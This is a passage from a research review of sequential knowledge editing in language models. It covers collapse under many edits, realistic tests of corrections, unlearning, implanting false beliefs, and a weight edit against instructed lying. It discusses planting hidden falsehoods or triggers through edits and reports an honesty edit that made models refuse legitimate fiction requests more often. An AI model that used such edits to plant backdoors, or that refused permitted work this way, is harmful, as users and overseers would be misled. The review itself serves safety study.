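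After 10,000 edits, ENCORE raised MEMIT's overall editing score from 50.1 to 73.7 on Llama-3-8B and from 67.9 to 76.0 on Llama2-7B. Average performance on six ordinary tasks stayed close to that of the unedited models. These results support the view that growing weights cause much of the damage. On GPT2-XL, however, ENCORE barely improved on plain MEMIT, scoring 74.6 against 74.2.

AlphaEdit (2024) instead projects each update onto directions that a sample of ordinary keys does not use, so the outputs for those keys hardly change. It reached 3,000 edits in the original paper, but the norm of the edited matrices still doubled over 10,000 edits.

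### Why growth feeds on itself

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the weights grow faster and faster. In the simple case where C is the identity matrix, one ROME-style edit changes the squared norm of the matrix as follows:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

The norm therefore grows whenever the new value v is longer than the old output Wk. In their measurements, both became longer as the norm grew, but the new values lengthened faster. Each edit increases the norm by a roughly constant percentage, so the growth compounds. They argue that a penalty like ENCORE's reduces the growth from each edit but doesn't stop the new values from getting longer.

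Their remedy is to rescale every new value to a fixed length before writing it. They set that length by making 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model. On Llama-3-8B, varying the length from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than one point. Rescaling did not weaken single edits.

An editor counts as collapsed here when its overall CounterFact score falls to 60. When facts were edited one at a time on Llama-3-8B, rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without rescaling and completed all 20,877 with it.

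*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* explains the collapse by direction instead of size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into a sum of simple maps, each taking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. In Llama-3-8B, the strongest maps, with only 5% of the total strength, alone recovered about 63% of the model's GLUE performance. Random noise in the strongest directions did severe damage, while the same amount in the weakest did almost none. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions gradually turned until they were almost at right angles to their original positions, and the model failed as they turned.

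The paper's method, REVIVE, removes from each update every part that reads from or writes to these strong directions. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, editors with this filter kept an average of 86% of the model's GLUE performance. Without it, performance had fallen to near zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and by 8,000 with AlphaEdit. The filter also limited the norm's growth. In one GPT-J layer, MEMIT raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, since a method designed to protect directions also stops most of the norm's growth.

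The three repairs have one weakness in common, which shows up on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact.

| Editor | Edits | Weight updates | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 100 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| AlphaEdit with rescaled values | 20,877 | 20,877 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

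All three write new facts reliably but leave the neighborhood score at about 60, not far above the 50 that a broken model gets. The edited models can still classify film reviews, but they have lost much of their accuracy on facts about subjects similar to the edited ones.

### Runs of up to two million edits

The longest runs of edits come from a different family of editors, which calculate the update from the gradient of the error instead of first solving for a value. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that the most durable of these, UltraEdit and RLEdit (both 2025), share a step that the paper calls lifelong normalization. The editor keeps a running mean and spread of the gradients from all edits so far, subtracts the mean from each new gradient and divides the result by the spread.

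They argue that the mean captures a push common to all edits, which would otherwise move the weights in the same direction with every update. Subtracting it leaves only what is specific to each fact, so successive updates lie nearly at right angles and interfere little. The estimates also improve as edits accumulate: the same later edits succeeded more often when the run included the earlier ones than when it started midway. The proof assumes that the gradients drift less and less over time, which the team could check only indirectly.

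Their own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and a more thorough normalization. They ran it for 500,000 edits on WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata, and for 2 million on another benchmark. On Llama-3-8B, efficacy (the success rate of edits) on WikiBigEdit fell from 81% after 17,000 edits to 72% after 500,000. The main test of general ability stops at 30,000 edits, when GLUE scores were still close to the original model's.

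The paper's evidence that normalization prevents collapse is weaker than it appears, because StableEdit without normalization failed to change Mistral-7B. Ma and colleagues call the drop in efficacy from 78.90% to 39.13% a dramatic collapse, but the unedited model scores 39.14%, and the other scores match just as closely.

The headline edit counts also depend on batching. ENCORE, REVIVE and StableEdit all wrote 100 facts per update, so 10,000 edits changed the weights only 100 times. StableEdit's 2 million edits amount to 20,000 updates, slightly fewer than the 20,877 single edits in Liu and colleagues' run. Counting updates instead of facts still does not make the runs fully comparable. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT collapsed after about 400 updates of one fact each, but after only 20 updates of 100 facts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. An operator who fixes errors one at a time as users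 report them therefore cannot infer a safe number of edits from a batched run.

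## What the evidence means for editing as a safety tool

Researchers have proposed three safety uses for editing: correcting false facts, removing dangerous knowledge and quickly patching harmful behavior. Besides a high efficacy score, these uses require that corrections hold when people ask ordinary questions, that the rest of the model keeps working, and that removed knowledge cannot be recovered. Editors like ROME and MEMIT fall short on each of these three requirements, in some tests after a single edit. Results are more encouraging for a different kind of weight edit, which changes a behavior once and needs no long sequence of edits.

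### The case for editing

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* that developers need editing because retraining is too slow. Developers normally make a model safe by fine-tuning it periodically. As models grow, they do this less often, and new risks appear between rounds, for instance after a geopolitical shift. An edit is orders of magnitude faster, and Wang and colleagues say that it changes specific unsafe knowledge while preserving the model's general stability. They also expect editing to correct faulty reasoning steps and to make safety updates more efficient for models that handle images as well as text. They propose using safety training to set broad limits and edits to deal with emerging threats.

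The survey acknowledges that too many edits can harm performance. It calls changing the original weights relatively "risky" and suggests that add-on modules may become the main approach. This matters a lot for emergency patching, which by nature involves a long sequence of edits. Researchers agree that editing is fast but disagree about whether an edit makes the intended change without affecting anything else.

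### Corrections in ordinary use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing could correct a model's real errors. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question sets, selected those that a model answered wrongly, and edited in the right answers. Six editing methods, applied one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B-chat, corrected 38.5% of the errors on average. Under the scoring used in earlier work, the figure was about 96%.

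Four features made the earlier scoring easier to pass. The test prompt was the same bare question used for the edit. While the model answered, the tester fed it the correct words so far (teacher forcing), so an early mistake could not spoil the rest. The tester also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one and gave partial credit for each matching token. The table shows how the success rate fell on Llama-3-8B as Yang and colleagues removed these aids one by one. They used the corrected version of ROME, so the fault in the original code did not affect these results.

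| Test conditions (cumulative) | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop comes from letting the model finish its answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, another wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. A patient user could still find the right answer in the first reply but would be misled by the second.

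The results were far worse after 1,000 sequential edits. The table shows averages over Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, except for MEND, which ran only on the first two. GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. The last column scores how well unrelated knowledge survived.

| Editor | Edits that hold, earlier scoring | Edits that hold, realistic test | Unrelated knowledge, realistic test |
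|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 95.3 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 68.8 | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| GRACE | 38.5 | 1.8 | 100 |
| ROME (corrected) | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports an average success rate of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, which reached 40.5%. But the 9.3% includes FT-M, and the average without it is about 2.8%. FT-M's success is of little use because the edited models lost nearly all their knowledge unrelated to the edits.

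ROME and MEMIT had already failed under the earlier scoring, where 1,000 single edits ruined the models, so realistic scoring is not the main reason for these figures. Batching helped MEMIT, which did best when it wrote all the facts in one update, but no method that Yang and colleagues tried in batches reached 30% at 1,000 edits. They did not test the repaired editors that control weight growth, and these might do better. The add-on modules that the safety survey favors also did badly. GRACE almost never delivered the correction, though it protected everything else.

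In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an edited model connects the new fact to the meaning of the sentence or only to the subject's name. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and the same sentence ending in "is not" with something else. They made 2,000 edits per dataset with each of nine editors, in batches of 100. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of negated ones.

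Including a negation in the edit itself made little difference. After an edit containing "is not English", the model still completed the plain sentence with "English" 81.5% of the time. This fits how these editors tie the new value to the subject's name, so that the words after the name have little influence.

The paper overstates how general the failure is by saying that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On WikiCounterfact, the Llama model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. The main results also do not show how often an unedited model makes the same mistake with facts from its training. Language models may handle unfinished negated sentences badly even without editing, in which case editing is only part of the cause.

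A second test avoids this problem by asking the model whether the edited statement is true or false. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but correctly judged only 37.3% of the same facts. A developer who corrected a dangerous medical error this way could have a model that recites the correction but often fails to confirm it when a user asks whether it is true.

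### Side effects on safety and judgment

Li and colleagues concluded that even a few dozen edits compromise a model's safety, but their main safety measure cannot support this conclusion. On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hate speech, Llama2-7B-chat scored 0.518 before editing and 0.487 after 20 ROME edits, a drop of about 29 answers out of 940. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 0.5. After 100 edits, when the model's MMLU score was almost zero, its ToxiGen score was back at 0.514. Many of the ruined models in their tables score exactly 0.4333 or 0.5667, which add up to one, as if each model gave the same answer to every question. The unedited Llama2-7B scored 0.428, no better than these ruined models.

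The decline is clearer on the other safety test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 0.392 to 0.264 after 50 ROME edits. Its MMLU score also fell sharply over the same edits, so the cause may be general damage rather than a specific loss of truthfulness. Neither test measures whether an edited model still refuses harmful requests, which is what most people would want to know about its safety.

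A study from September 2026 found a subtler side effect. Many deployed models answer with the help of retrieved documents and must choose between a document and their own stored knowledge when the two conflict. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured this choice on facts that no edit had touched. For a question q and a passage c, the measure is

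M(q, c) = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

The remembered answer is the one the unedited model gives when it has no passage to read. A large positive M means the model strongly favors the alternative, and a large negative M means it strongly favors the remembered answer. In an unedited model, M varies widely from fact to fact. If editing makes M vary less, the model treats different facts more alike.

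Anand tested 174 facts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using three kinds of passages. Some agreed with the model's memory, some presented a different answer as a genuine update, and some falsely asserted a different answer, either plainly or with a false claim of authority. The table shows the results after 1,000 edits, and the spread is for plain false passages. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The noise row is a control that replaces the edits with random changes of matching size.

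| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of M (unedited = 1) | Increase in selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The last column concerns systems that answer only when they are confident. Anand ranked the model's decisions by the margin between the two answers, calculated the error rate for each share of questions answered, and took the area under the resulting curve. This area increased, which means the ranking itself got worse, because shrinking all margins equally would not change the area. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

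The headline result, an unchanged MMLU score with a 36% narrower spread, comes from LoRA and not from ROME or MEMIT. Although its MMLU score held, the LoRA model's perplexity tripled. Random noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 26 increased selective error by 0.088, not far below LoRA's 0.107, but it also cut MMLU to 0.3725. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of about 400 questions, too few to rule out a small change in the LoRA model's score.

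MEMIT provides the stronger evidence. It barely raised perplexity and lowered the MMLU score by about two points, but it increased selective error more than the strongest noise did. The effect came from its five edited layers together, since updating any one layer alone had almost no effect and removing any one layer's update undid only about half of the narrowing.

LoRA made the model more likely to keep its own answer when a passage contradicted it, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept the passage. Both made it worse at telling reliable passages from unreliable ones. In a full retrieval test, in which each question retrieved a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. This was a deliberate stress test, since real searches seldom return one of each. The size of the effect on other models is also uncertain. On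 Mistral-7B, it varied threefold depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits.

In the same study, three of the five pairings of model and method fell to chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen, and MEMIT and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the scores for neighboring facts looked normal. Anand departed from the published settings in only one way, using 20,000 samples instead of 100,000 to save time when computing the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect ordinary keys. This may have made those two methods more destructive, but it cannot explain the LoRA collapse. A developer who checks a safety patch only with the usual editing scores could therefore miss this kind of damage and release the model.

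### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model is harder than correcting it, because someone may try to get the knowledge back. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) review methods for making a model forget, including editing. They argue that these methods typically mask a capability and leave the underlying patterns largely untouched. Further fine-tuning can quickly restore the knowledge, in some studies even with a small amount of harmless, unrelated data. This is a particular problem for open models, which anyone can fine-tune.

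A model may also reconstruct deleted information from the harmless knowledge it retains. A developer can delete one method of making a dangerous chemical, but general chemistry may be enough to derive another. Deleting too much can also cause problems, since a model without knowledge of security flaws cannot recognize or avoid them. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the target is a specific piece of data rather than a broad ability.

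They also describe a problem with repeated removal that closely resembles gradual forgetting. Each removal lowers the model's performance somewhat, and the next one starts from the weakened model. This matters for ROME and MEMIT because each edit changes only one association between a subject and an answer. Removing a whole field of knowledge would take a very large number of edits, although MEMIT can make many of them in one update.

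In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply an edit replaces what a model knew before. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in the studies of long editing runs. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive system prompt and with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true.

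Besides asking for the fact directly, the team had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on the baking temperature. The team also told the model that its training had included something false, and used another model to argue against the fact over four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly in all the tests, often implanting one aspect of a fact but not a coherent set of consequences. With the system prompt, the model used the false fact in the practical tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Training on synthetic documents usually worked in both kinds of test, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

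The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for short, separate facts. Each "fact" in the test was a description several paragraphs long, which the team had to break into single-sentence edits. Safety uses often involve connected knowledge of this kind, so training on synthetic documents seems the better method for them, though it loses much of the speed that made editing attractive. The trained model also brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions unless each synthetic document had a special marker before it and the training data included an equal number of ordinary web pages.

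### Changing a behavior with one edit

One edit may be enough for safety repairs that target a behavior instead of a list of facts. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from lying when instructed to. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one asking for a true answer to a question and the other for a false answer, and recorded which internal channels were much more active when the prompt asked for a false answer. They then rescaled the 4% of weights in each matrix that contributed most to this difference. The method needs no gradients and, in its basic form, only 25 questions.

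Editing raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% across five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, on a benchmark that instructs models to deceive. With a system prompt demanding honesty instead, the share was 77.4%. A separate edit reduced the share of sexist replies from 57.9% to 24.3%, and to 11.9% when combined with a prompt asking for fairness. Unlike prompts, these edits stay in place when someone else controls the instructions.

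These edits also have side effects. The edit against sexism lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The honesty edit made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, as in fiction. In multi-turn conversations, it raised the share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it slightly on Phi-4-mini and by seven points on Falcon3-3B. It had no effect on lies that a model tells because of an incentive rather than an instruction.

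The results are still the best evidence here that weight edits can patch models quickly, but they do not show that such patches can accumulate safely. Each behavior needs its own edit, and the main experiments apply only one edit at a time. Changing 4% of the weights in every attention and feed-forward matrix is also much broader than a ROME edit.

### Misuse

Anyone with access to a model's weights can edit them for harmful ends. Gupta and colleagues noted that edits that disable a model could serve as attacks, and Youssef and colleagues argued in a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2025 that editing poses serious safety risks. A model that works normally apart from one planted falsehood or hidden trigger is harder to detect than a disabled one, and Wang and colleagues expect checks for broader shifts in behavior to miss such changes.

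Cumulative damage is a much smaller obstacle for attackers than for defenders. A developer who patches a model for years needs thousands of edits to work together, whereas an attacker may need only one, and single edits usually leave unrelated answers intact. Edits are shallow, which also limits attackers, since a planted falsehood may fail when a user rephrases the question or asks the model to check it. Editing a model to change its behavior may also offer attackers little. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested whether their technique could make a model lie more, it was less effective than telling the model to lie.
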